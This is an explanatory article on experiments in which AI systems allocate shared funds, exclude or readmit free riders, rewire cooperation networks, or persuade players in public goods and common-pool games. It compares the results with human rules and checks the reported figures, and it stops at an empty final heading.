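*R* is a player's payout from the fund divided by their endowment, added up over ten rounds, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If a player with 2 coins a round receives 0.2 coins more per round under rule A, the difference in *R* adds up to 1 over the game, and the virtual player votes for A about 80% of the time. A player with 10 coins a round would have to receive 1 coin more per round to vote the same way. An allocator can therefore win poorer players' votes with fewer coins, as long as the rich player keeps contributing.

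The researchers then trained the allocator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The allocator was rewarded for winning votes from the virtual players. In each of 10,000 training steps, they played 512 games under the allocator and 512 under a rival rule, then voted for one or the other.

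To find a strong rival, the researchers built a family of rules with two settings. One controlled how much a player's payout depended on their own contribution instead of the others', and the other controlled whether contributions counted in coins or as fractions. The family includes the three simple rules. In a tournament among virtual voters, the rule of shares by fraction beat every other rule, although it won only 53.3% of the votes against shares by contribution.

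Finally, new people played under the allocator and voted on it. The researchers added these games to their data, retrained the virtual players and the allocator, and repeated the process.

### The rule it found

The trained allocator mostly paid by fraction, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins.

Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and three give everything while the fourth gives 4. If the allocator shared the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave, the fourth player would receive 6.4 coins and the others 16 each. If it excluded anyone who gave less than half, the fourth player would receive nothing and the others about 18.1 each. The fourth player would then end the round with only the 6 coins they kept, instead of 12.4.

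Nobody explained the rules to the players, so they had to work out each one from the payouts. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest that the allocator overpaid contributors so that players would learn faster that giving was worthwhile.

A strict cut-off might also lead people who are unwilling to give half to give nothing. The player who gave 4 coins, for example, would have done better to keep all 10. The real allocator reduced payments more smoothly, which would weaken this effect.

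The allocator had no memory, so a free rider who gave everything in the next round would immediately receive a full share. The researchers left memory out partly to make the rule easier to understand. Anyone can plot it as a map of what the allocator pays for each combination of contributions, which would be much harder if payments also depended on the players' past behavior.

### How people voted

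In the main tests, groups played ten practice rounds with equal shares. They then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. The participants, all recruited online in the United Kingdom and the United States, did not know that one of the "referees" was an AI.

The preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), breaks down the votes. The table shows the percentage who voted for the AI's rule over each rival. The rival in the last column is an allocator that the researchers trained on simulated rational players.

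| Coins per round | Equal shares | By contribution | By fraction | Rationally trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| All | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

The AI's rule beat all three simple rules overall, but its lead over shares by fraction was small. The published vote share in that comparison is 54.5%, but the true share may be slightly lower, because the five rows of that column add up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8%.

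A difference of four or five points between individual rows could also easily be due to chance. When everyone has 10 coins, sharing by contribution and sharing by fraction are the same rule, yet the AI won 59.9% of the votes against one and 64.5% against the other.

In the most unequal groups, most people preferred shares by fraction to the AI's rule. When Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes, with no reliable difference between the rules. The result may be weak because a player with 2 coins can give only none, half or all of them. Someone who gives 1 coin is right at the cut-off, and might find a small payout unfair after giving half of very little.

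The virtual players were realistic enough to produce a popular rule, but their votes did not predict in which conditions it would be popular. They gave the AI between 51.0% and 51.9% of the votes against shares by fraction in all five conditions, whereas real people gave it between 43.5% and 64.5%.

The votes also reflect self-interest more than fairness. Participants answered questions about the two referees after voting, and by far the best predictor of their vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off. An allocator that aims to win as many votes as possible can also leave a minority worse off.

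### Why the rationally trained allocator failed

If people only learn to maximise their earnings, an allocator shouldn't need human data. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second allocator on simulated rational players. These players knew the rule exactly, and after each round they changed their contributions in whichever direction would earn them more, assuming the others' contributions stayed the same. They still voted by the formula the researchers had derived from people's votes.

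In unequal groups, this allocator learned to pay most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the rich one, which should be a good way to win three votes out of four. But when real people played, the rich players quickly stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone, including the poorer players.

In a group whose players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, if everyone gives all their coins, the allocator could split the whole fund among the three poorer players. They would get about 8.5 coins each, compared with 6.4 under equal shares. Once the rich player stops giving, the allocator can pay them at most 3.2 each. So over ten rounds, the poorer players would do better under this policy than under equal shares only if the rich player kept giving for more than six rounds.

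The researchers chose settings that made the rational players settle on their final contributions near the end of a ten-round game. If the simulated rich players were slower to stop giving than real ones, the policy would have looked better in training than it was. This is a possible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

When everyone had the same number of coins, the two allocators were about equally popular. The rationally trained one also did fairly well in the two most unequal conditions, with 44.6% and 48.6% of the votes. Most of its overall losing margin came from the moderately unequal groups.

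Training without human data can work when the goal is something other than winning votes. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained an allocator on simulated players to maximise the group's total earnings. In tests on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10:5:4:3, it raised total earnings more than equal shares, random shares or either kind of proportional shares. This goal gives no incentive to drive away the largest contributor, so the allocator may depend less on data about how people vote. But many participants dropped out, and the researchers had to discard 39% of the responses.

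### Could people do better?

Koster and colleagues also had 61 former players act as referees. They practised on virtual players for up to an hour, saw after each practice game how many votes they had won, and later earned £2 for every real vote. Then 244 new people each played one game under a human referee and one under the AI, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The AI won 62.4% of the votes.

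The human referees responded less than the AI to what people gave. They were reluctant to pay the rich player very little, even for a small contribution, and they paid poorer players too little for giving most of what they had. Speed does not explain the result, because the researchers delayed the AI's decisions, which took slightly longer than the referees'.

The referees had one advantage in being able to remember earlier rounds, but each had completed only three full practice games and a short refresher, whereas the AI had trained on about 5 million simulated games. The experiment shows that the AI could beat motivated beginners, but we can't infer from it how the AI would compare with someone who had managed a shared fund for years.

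### Training without a chosen rival

The researchers had to choose a good rival for the first allocator to train against. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed this step by having the allocator compete with copies of itself.

The researchers started with a random rule for sharing out the fund. Groups played two games under the same rule, then voted for the game they preferred. People behaved differently in the two games, so one could turn out better than the other, and the votes showed which outcomes people liked. The researchers trained virtual players on the players' contributions and votes, used these virtual players to improve the rule, and recruited new people to play under the improved version.

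After seven repetitions with 1,656 people, the allocator stopped improving. Its rule was much the same as before, including the low payments for low contributions. It won 54.3% of the votes against shares by fraction, which is close to the original result but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its training used about a quarter as many human games as the original.

Repeating the process also helps with a more general problem. Virtual players learn from how people behaved under old rules, but a new rule can put the players in situations those people never faced. In the *HCMD-zero* experiments, virtual players trained on behaviour under early versions of the rule became worse at predicting what people would do as the rule changed. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because researchers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need the rule to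 collect the data for the model.

Newer studies have mostly extended the allocator in simulations without human players. The allocator in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) infers players' hidden traits from their behaviour and tries to maximise their total earnings. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trained an allocator for players connected in networks, then converted what it had learned into readable rules based on how much of the resource is available and how many connections a player has.

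Language models might eventually replace the small networks that imitate people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), language models played public goods games using profiles of 3,691 real participants. The researchers compared the simulated groups' earnings with those in 250 real games. These games came from 40 designs that were not in the data used for the profiles, so the models had to predict behaviour under unfamiliar rules. An allocator's virtual players must also do this whenever it tries a new way of sharing out the fund.

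### Gaming the allocator

In Koster and colleagues' experiments, the allocator knew exactly how many coins everyone had. Outside the laboratory, people can hide what they own, which would be a serious problem for a rule that pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute.

Suppose the player with 10 coins claims to have only 2 and gives both, while the others also give their 2 coins. All four then appear to have given everything, so the allocator pays each of them 3.2 coins. The rich player ends up with 11.2, compared with 10 for openly giving nothing and 6.4 for honestly giving everything. A cut-off at half would not prevent this, because the player appears to have given 100%. Dividing the fund by the amount each player contributes avoids the problem, because the payout doesn't depend on what a player claims to own.

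People could also time their contributions to avoid the cut-off. Suppose everyone has 10 coins, and one player wants to give only 40% of theirs over the game. With a strict cut-off at half, giving 4 coins every round would leave that player with 6 coins a round. Because the allocator has no memory, they could instead give everything in four rounds out of ten and nothing in the other six. If the others always give everything, this earns an average of 12.4 coins a round. Giving everything every round would earn 16, so in an equal group a player who cared only about money would do that instead.

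In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), an AI set income taxes in a small virtual economy, and the simulated workers found a similar trick that did work. High earners learned to earn more in some years and less in others, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low tax rates. They did not do this under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and an uneven income usually means more tax. The AI still improved the balance between equality and productivity by 12% over a standard economic formula in one version of the economy. An allocator can therefore do some good even when people game it, especially if it trains with players who are trying to game it.

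Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences or circumstances. Researchers who use neural networks to design auctions often train for this property directly. As *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) explains, they can penalize rules during training if bidders gain by lying under them. Koster and colleagues' training had no such penalty, and their virtual players imitated people who had no way to hide coins. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that someone could probably train a player to disrupt an allocator of this kind.

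People may also feel freer to exploit a machine than a person. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, though Japanese participants did not.

### Gaming the training

Koster and colleagues designed their vote so that nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the four votes. Each vote for a rule therefore raised its chance by 25 percentage points, however the others voted.

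But this protects only the vote. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their games will train a future allocator might play differently to try to influence it. Rich participants could stop giving whenever the allocator reduced their share slightly. Virtual players would learn to do the same, and the next allocator might pay the rich more to keep them contributing.

False votes would have had little effect on Koster and colleagues' allocator, because its virtual players voted by a fixed formula. The allocator in Balaguer and colleagues' *HCMD-zero* is more vulnerable to them, because its virtual players learned how to vote from participants' votes. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge strategic voting as a limitation.

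Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied AI systems that learn from several people's stated preferences. They proved that under one existing method, a single person who misreports their preferences can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But a fully strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, can also produce poor results. With four people, it can achieve at most a quarter of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

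Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians, which limits how much anyone gains by exaggerating. Suppose five people think the rich player should receive 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the fund. If the last person says 100% instead, the average rises from 50% to 58%, but the median stays at 50%. Their method applies this idea to estimates of people's preferences and is approximately strategyproof under certain assumptions.

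Real people change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants accept or reject proposed splits of money. Those who knew their answers would train an AI to propose splits changed their answers to teach it to be fair, even when they would never benefit from the training themselves.

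In a later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to proposals. They tended to reject unfair offers, although they could have earned more, both at the time and later, by accepting them and so teaching the AI to do the same. The researchers think people in this position rely more on intuitions about fairness than on calculation.

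Virtual players trained on such people might therefore object to unfair treatment more than people normally do, and an allocator might learn to penalise free riders too harshly. Hiding the purpose of the games could prevent this, but would be hard to justify if the allocator would later divide those people's money. Recruiting the same people again wouldn't help. In the 2024 study, participants who had trained the AI kept answering differently in a later session, even though the researchers had told them their answers would no longer train anything.

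## Should an AI exclude free riders, forgive them or place them among cooperators?

The allocator that learned to win votes could penalise free riders without stopping them from contributing in the next round. Penalising them is harder for an allocator in charge of a common pool, because a player who receives nothing cannot return anything to the pool.

Koster and colleagues studied this problem in a four-player common-pool game, where returned units grow by 40%. To maintain a full pool of 200 units, the players must return about 71% of it each round, which leaves 57 units for them to keep. That limit doesn't depend on the number of players, so four players can keep about 14 units each, or one player can keep all 57.

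### How proportional shares shut people out

Equal shares never penalise anyone, and the pool almost always ran out. The obvious alternative is to pay people in proportion to what they returned in the previous round:

share = pool × own return / total returns

Under this rule, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing for the rest of the game. The rule also gradually pushes out people who return only a little less than the others.

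Suppose three players return 75% of what they receive and the fourth returns 60%. Together they return almost exactly enough in the first round. But the fourth player's share is 80% of each of the others' in round 2, 64% in round 3, and so on. By round 11 the fourth player receives about 7 units while the others receive 64 each, and in round 20 the fourth player's share drops below one unit. Because players could return only whole units, the fourth player can then return nothing and is permanently excluded.

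When only one player is left, the dilemma disappears because that player bears the whole loss from emptying the pool. Koster and colleagues quote an old maxim that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

### What the trained allocator did

The researchers trained an AI allocator on virtual players, as in their earlier work, but gave it a memory and rewarded it for the players' surplus, the total number of units they kept over the whole game. They compared it with three fixed rules, including a "mixed" rule that averaged equal and proportional shares. Each allocator played with 40 groups for 40 rounds, and nobody explained the rules to the players.

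The table includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns everything.

| | Surplus | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed shares | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | Highest of the fixed rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
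| Trained AI | About 150% above proportional shares | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The last figure is uncertain. The paper says 55% of the AI's lasting games still had all four players, which would be about 36% of all its games. But 26 of its 40 games lasted, and no whole number out of 26 comes to 55%. The 55% may instead be a share of all 40 games, since 22 out of 40 is exactly 55%.

Groups with equal or mixed shares had low Gini coefficients mainly because nobody in them earned much. The AI's games lasted about as often as those with proportional shares but kept more people in. Among the AI's lasting games, the groups with the largest surplus tended to be the most equal, whereas under proportional shares they were the least equal.

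When players returned nothing, the AI typically withheld their share for one to five rounds and then made them a more generous offer. It was also stricter when the pool was low. In an earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) report a test in which they gave the AI a false figure for the size of the pool. When the figure was 90% below the true size, the AI divided the units about as unequally as the proportional rule did.

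Koster and colleagues think the generous offers coaxed players into cooperating. Their evidence is that the AI's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before. But players can't return more than they receive, so larger offers would lead to larger returns even if they didn't change anyone's willingness to cooperate.

### How long should an exclusion last?

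A player in a full common pool who keeps all 50 units instead of the sustainable 14 or so gains about 36. The player then loses about 14 units in each round of exclusion, which adds up to 29 over two rounds, less than the gain, and 43 over three. So for someone who cares only about money, the AI's longer exclusions were enough to make free riding unprofitable, but its shorter ones were not.

A generous offer after an exclusion weakens the deterrent. If the AI offered 80 units after every three-round exclusion, a player who always kept everything would average 20 units a round, more than the 14 from cooperating. The offer is worth making only if enough players respond by cooperating.

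In some experiments with people, longer exclusions worked better. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, put 208 people in Lyon into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, members could each take up to 20 tokens from a shared account of 80, and every token left there paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the incentives were the same as in the ordinary public goods game. If at least two members voted to exclude someone, that person sat out and earned 10 tokens a round.

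| Exclusion | Average taken per person | Average earnings, including excluded members |
|---|---|---|
| Not possible | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| One round | 10.1 | 21.6 |
| Three rounds | 5.0 | 22.6 |
| One to three rounds, chosen by vote | 7.3 | 22.5 |

The threat of three rounds of exclusion restrained members more than the threat of one. One round should have been enough to deter a selfish player in a cooperative group, who would gain 12 tokens by taking everything and then lose 22 by sitting out, but members couldn't be sure that the others would vote to exclude them. The averages for tokens taken cover rounds with at least three active members.

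Average earnings hardly changed, because when members sat out, the groups lost most of what they had gained from cooperation. Those who stayed in earned more, about 26 tokens a round with three-round exclusions, compared with 22 when exclusion was impossible.

Solda and Villeval also looked at how much people took after returning from exclusion. When the length of exclusion was fixed, people excluded for three rounds took about 4 fewer tokens than those excluded for one, after accounting for how much they had taken before. When group members chose the length, people excluded for longer took more on their return, possibly in part because members gave the longest exclusions to the most persistent free riders.

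Some excluded people took revenge by voting to exclude every other active member as soon as they returned. When the length of exclusion was fixed, 43% did so after one round out and 27% after three. When members had chosen the length, only 8% did so after one round, but 50% did after two and 46% after three. People may have seen a one-round exclusion as lenient when they knew it could have been three.

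An AI that can vary how long it excludes people might benefit in the same way, as long as they know that it could have excluded them for longer. It might also anger those it excludes for longest, who could retaliate against the group by refusing to cooperate.

Even permanent exclusion can work if people know about it in advance. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), groups could vote to expel members for the rest of the game. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, and these groups earned significantly more than groups that couldn't expel anyone. According to the 2004 working-paper version, groups expelled only their lowest contributors, and contributions fell sharply in the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible.

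Proportional shares also exclude people permanently, but they did much worse. Players in Koster and colleagues' first experiment didn't know the rule, so the threat of exclusion couldn't deter them. That can't be the only reason, because the researchers explained the rule in a second experiment and it still produced a smaller surplus than the AI. People who could vote to expel someone could also overlook a small shortfall, whereas the proportional rule reduced a player's share for every shortfall.

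### A simple rule distilled from the AI

Koster and colleagues turned what they had learned from the AI into a rule that players could understand. It combines equal and proportional shares, and the mix depends on how full the pool is:

share = *w* × (pool / 4) + (1 − *w*) × (pool × own return / total returns)

*w* = (pool / 200)^22

The researchers tried many exponents on their virtual players, and 22 produced the largest surplus. With such a high exponent, *w* falls quickly as the pool shrinks, so the rule shares equally only when the pool is almost full. The table shows what happens after a round in which three players return equal amounts and the fourth returns nothing.

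| Pool | *w* | Fourth player receives | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 27.9 | 55.7 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 58.2 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 58.5 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 56.3 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 50.0 |

When the pool holds less than about 169 units, the fourth player receives less than one unit and so can't return anything. But the exclusion is temporary, because the player's share grows again as the others refill the pool.

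Suppose the fourth player keeps all 50 units in the first round, and the other three always return 75%. The pool drops to 157.5 units. In rounds 2 and 3, the fourth player receives 0.2 and 0.6 units, too little to return any. In round 4 they receive 1.7. If they then start returning 75% too, their share rises to about 7, then 21, and by round 7 they are back to 50. (This ignores the need to return whole units.)

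If the fourth player never returns anything, their share instead settles at about 9 units a round, while each of the others keeps about 15. Free riding then leaves the fourth player worse off, since they would keep 12.5 units a round by returning 75% like everyone else.

This result depends heavily on how much the other three return. If they return exactly the sustainable 71%, the pool stays at around 150 and the fourth player stays out for good. A player can be let back in only if the others return more than that.

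If the others return 85%, however, they refill the pool so quickly that the free rider alternates between receiving 50 units and about 4. The free rider averages 27 units a round, while each of the others keeps about 8. The rule protects the pool well but leaves very generous people open to exploitation.

It can also seem arbitrary, because the penalty depends largely on what everyone else did. A player who returns nothing receives 15.4 units if the pool is at 190 and almost nothing if it is at 150. Under the graduated sanctions that Ostrom described, a penalty depends on what the person did and how often.

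### Why players preferred the simple rule

In their second experiment, Koster and colleagues assigned 40 groups to each of three methods: the AI, the simple rule and proportional shares. The AI and the simple rule produced similar surpluses, both larger than those under proportional shares. Inequality was lowest under the simple rule.

The researchers then retrained the AI on data from 990 games and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. This time the AI produced a larger surplus, but the simple rule still led to more equal earnings. In simulations, also rewarding the AI for equality during training made its results more equal but reduced the surplus.

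Players nevertheless rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

We can't tell how much of this preference was due to the explanation. Before the game, the researchers told some players how the simple rule worked: when the pool was full, everyone would get a share, and when it was low, those who had returned the most would get more. They told the other players only that the AI aimed to make them all as much money as possible. Each person rated only the allocator they had played with. The simple rule also led to more equal earnings, which could make it seem fairer even to people who didn't understand it. To separate these causes, researchers could leave the simple rule unexplained for some groups and explain the AI's policy more fully to others.

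The AI may also have treated some people unfairly. The supplementary data in the 2024 version show that it sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, and did so more often than the simple rule. A player who had cooperated and then received nothing would have had good reason to call the AI unfair, and no way to find out why this had happened.

Players might also learn to exploit an allocator that readmits them. Koster and colleagues tested this by having the same groups play three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. From the first game to the third, the surplus rose under the retrained AI and fell under proportional shares, so the AI's policy became more effective as players gained experience, at least over this period.

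### Placing free riders among cooperators

The AI that McKee and colleagues trained could only recommend changes to the links between players, not withhold money. Each group of 16 played 15 rounds, and on average 69.5% of players cooperated at the start.

| | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Cooperators clustered together | 11 | 61.2% |
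| Trained AI | 13 | 77.7% |

The clustering policy separated cooperators from defectors, which protects cooperators and makes defecting less profitable. The AI also connected cooperators with one another whenever it could, but it recommended keeping many links between defectors and cooperators and breaking nearly all links between defectors. By the middle of the game, a typical defector had only a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators. Cooperators had many neighbours, including some defectors.

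This weakens the incentive to defect. Cooperating costs a player 0.05 units per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.1. A player with 12 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, earns 1.0 by defecting and 0.4 by cooperating. With only five neighbours, all cooperating, the player earns 0.5 by defecting and 0.25 by cooperating. Defecting still earns more, but the extra gain falls from 0.6 units to 0.25, and the defector can take advantage of only five people.

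In this example, the defector with five neighbours also earns slightly more than the cooperator with 12. In the experiment, too, defectors' average earnings never fell below cooperators'. So the AI didn't raise cooperation by making defection unprofitable. The most likely explanation is that many defectors were conditional cooperators who started cooperating when almost everyone around them did. McKee and colleagues also mention fairness and conformity as possible motives, but they didn't test any of these explanations directly.

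Who was connected to whom mattered more than how many links there were. Cooperation declined over time under a policy that gave players about as many links as the AI did but ignored who cooperated. It declined steeply under a policy that connected as many people as possible.

The AI also became stricter during the game. In the first four rounds, it suggested an average of 1.4 links to cooperators per defector per round, but in the last four rounds the average was only 0.9. The researchers copied this pattern in a simple "encouragement" rule based only on the round number and on what players had just done. The rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the AI.

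McKee and colleagues trained the AI with simulated players based on how people behaved in the other three conditions, so at least some of those groups must have played before the AI's groups did. This weakens the main comparison, because people recruited at different times may differ. But such differences wouldn't easily explain why cooperation rose during the AI's games and fell during the others.

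### When pools overlap

Unlike the two experiments, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* studied several common pools with overlapping members, as when a farmer shares a well with some neighbours and a pasture with others. Its 50 players were all simulated. Each belonged to their own pool and their neighbours' pools, and could contribute only if they held a minimum amount.

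Equal shares led to almost no cooperation. With proportional shares, about half of the players cooperated and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65, because players who fell below the minimum could never recover. In networks where a few players had many connections, a trained AI raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The AI needed a lot of help to succeed. Training worked in seven of eight runs when the AI first imitated a set of simple rules that included a version of Koster and colleagues' distilled rule. When the researchers left that rule out, all eight runs failed.

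The AI also performed worse in some new networks and longer games, where a simpler rule based on its behaviour held up better. The rule depended on how many connections a pool's central player had. It let poorly connected players keep more of their own pool at some resource levels, rewarded moderately connected players mostly according to their contributions, and shared the pool more equally around the best-connected players once resources were plentiful.

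These simulated players used a fixed formula to copy neighbours who earned more. They couldn't resent a penalty or feel obliged by a generous offer, so the results are better evidence of who becomes too poor to contribute than of how people would react.

### Comparing the responses

An AI that detects a free rider has at least four options.

| Response | What free riding earns | Cost to the group | If the AI is wrong about someone | Chance to return |
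|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | More than cooperating | Others cut back, and a common pool may run out | Nothing happens | Always |
| Lasting exclusion | One good round, then nothing | Everything the person would have contributed | They lose the rest of the game | None |
| Brief exclusion | Less than cooperating, if long enough | A few rounds of contributions | They lose a few rounds | After the exclusion |
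| Placement among cooperators | Still more than cooperating, but less than in a large cooperative neighbourhood | A few cooperators subsidise the free rider | They have fewer contacts for a while | Every round |

Mistaken exclusions add up quickly when they are permanent. Suppose an AI wrongly excludes each cooperator 1% of the time in each round. If exclusion is permanent, each cooperator has a 33% chance of being excluded within 40 rounds, and a group of four cooperators has only a 20% chance of keeping all its members. The average cooperator misses about seven rounds, compared with just over one if each exclusion lasts three rounds.

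Perfect information may not prevent such mistakes. The AI in the common-pool game saw every return and still sometimes excluded people who had just returned a lot. Outside the laboratory, an AI would also have to tell people who won't contribute from people who can't. Lasting exclusion therefore seems hard to justify unless the group can check who broke the rule and has already given that person a chance to change.

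Doing nothing is easiest to justify when a shortfall is small or may be accidental. But if the AI does nothing about a persistent free rider, conditional cooperators will probably contribute less, and in the ordinary public goods game this can reduce the group's earnings more than the free riding itself does.

### Why both studies can be right

One AI succeeded by temporarily cutting off free riders, and the other by keeping them connected to cooperators. These results are compatible because free riders do different kinds of damage in the two games.

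In the network game, a cooperator loses from a link to a defector, but the two together gain 0.05 units, and they would gain 0.1 if the defector started cooperating. Breaking the link therefore reduces the group's total earnings. Defecting also doesn't use up anything the group needs in the next round.

In the common pool, giving a free rider a share reduces the next round's supply. Suppose the pool holds 200 units and three players return 75% of whatever they receive. If the allocator gives the free rider an equal share, the other three refill the pool to only 157.5 units, whereas they refill it completely if the allocator divides everything among them. The group's maximum surplus is 57 units a round with or without the free rider, so a brief exclusion need not make the group worse off.

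The games also differ in when a free rider can start cooperating. A defector in the network can do so in any round if they have at least one neighbour, but an excluded player in the common pool must wait until the allocator gives them something, so readmission is especially important there. The allocator's renewed offer and the defector's small neighbourhood both give a free rider a chance to cooperate while limiting how much the group can lose.

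Both AIs were also more lenient when leniency was likely to do less harm or more good. The common-pool allocator shared more equally when the pool was full enough that a few free riders would not deplete it. The network AI was most lenient early on, when a reformed defector still had many rounds left to cooperate.

The best approach for a real group therefore depends partly on whether free riders use up what the others need. Someone who reads a shared online encyclopaedia without editing it leaves as much for everyone else, so an AI could introduce them to active editors, and the group would lose little if they never contributed. A fisher who exceeds their quota leaves fewer fish to breed. An AI managing the quotas might suspend the fisher's quota for a few weeks, then restore it and pair them with crews that keep to their limits. Neither experiment tested such a combination.

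## Can an AI raise cooperation by advising, talking or taking part?

An AI with no power over money or contacts can't make free riding less profitable. It can only try to change people's choices by asking, persuading or setting an example. It would be easier to introduce than an allocator, because the group wouldn't have to hand over its fund. But people already urge one another to cooperate, so we need to know what an ordinary appeal achieves before we can judge one from an AI.

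### An appeal without AI

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, tested a message recommending full contributions on students at the University of Auckland. The 404 participants played in groups of four. In each round, every player had 10 tokens and could give some to a shared fund, which the experimenters doubled. After ten ordinary rounds, some groups received a message telling everyone to give all 10 tokens every round, because each would then get 20 back. An experimenter also read it aloud, before every remaining round in a 20-round game or before every fourth round in a 30-round game. In other groups, members could punish one another instead.

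The table shows average earnings per person in New Zealand dollars for groups that stayed together. Players earn $0.50 a round if nobody contributes and $1 if everyone contributes everything.

| | Round 11 | Last round | Average from round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds, no change | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 20 rounds, message | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 20 rounds, punishment | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
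| 30 rounds, message | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 30 rounds, punishment | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 30 rounds, message and surprise restart | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The message worked immediately, but its effect wore off. Based on earnings in the 30-round game, people gave about 9.4 tokens each in round 11 (when they earned $0.97) and only 2.4 in the last round (when they earned $0.62). Punishment started badly but improved, and was ahead of the message by the end.

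Groups in the last row expected to finish after round 22, then agreed to play eight more rounds. They earned the most on average of the groups that played 30 rounds, but their lead over the groups with only the message could be due to chance.

### Persuasion by an AI

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had an AI chat privately with each player. They recruited 1,283 people online to play 307 five-round games in groups of about five. Each player had 10 tokens a round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 each to prevent a flood. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose what they had kept.

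Players first stated what they planned to give. Some then chatted with the AI for at least 30 seconds before making their final decision. The researchers instructed the AI to encourage either higher or lower contributions, and in some games it adapted its arguments to the player's score on a test of concern for others. Other players instead read a fixed message in favour of giving.

| | Rounds in which the group met its target | Average contribution | Average bonus |
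|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 of 5 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative AI's effect faded after the first round, while the selfish AI's lasted the whole game. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI may entrench selfish behaviour more easily than cooperation. The overall averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, for two reasons. First, groups already met the target in three-quarters of rounds without help, so they had much less room to improve than to get worse. The cooperative AI achieved 36% to 43% of the possible improvement, and the selfish AI caused 32% to 46% of the possible damage. Second, the selfish AI suggested larger changes, typically a cut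 of two or three tokens, while the cooperative AI suggested an increase of about one. Neither reason explains why only the selfish AI's effect lasted.

This game was also an easier test for a cooperative AI than the public goods game. If everyone else gives 6 tokens, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4. A player who gives nothing keeps 10 only if there is no flood, and so keeps 2 on average. The AI could therefore appeal to self-interest, while an AI in a public goods game would have to ask people to give up money.

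Oddly, the fixed message did nothing here, although the one in Auckland doubled contributions at first. One possible reason is that the Auckland students heard the experimenter read the message to the whole room, so they knew everyone else had heard it too. They could expect the others to give more, which matters to conditional cooperators. A private message gives people less reason to expect that. If this is right, an AI mediator should address the group as a whole, but neither study tested this explanation.

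### What an ordinary chatbot advises

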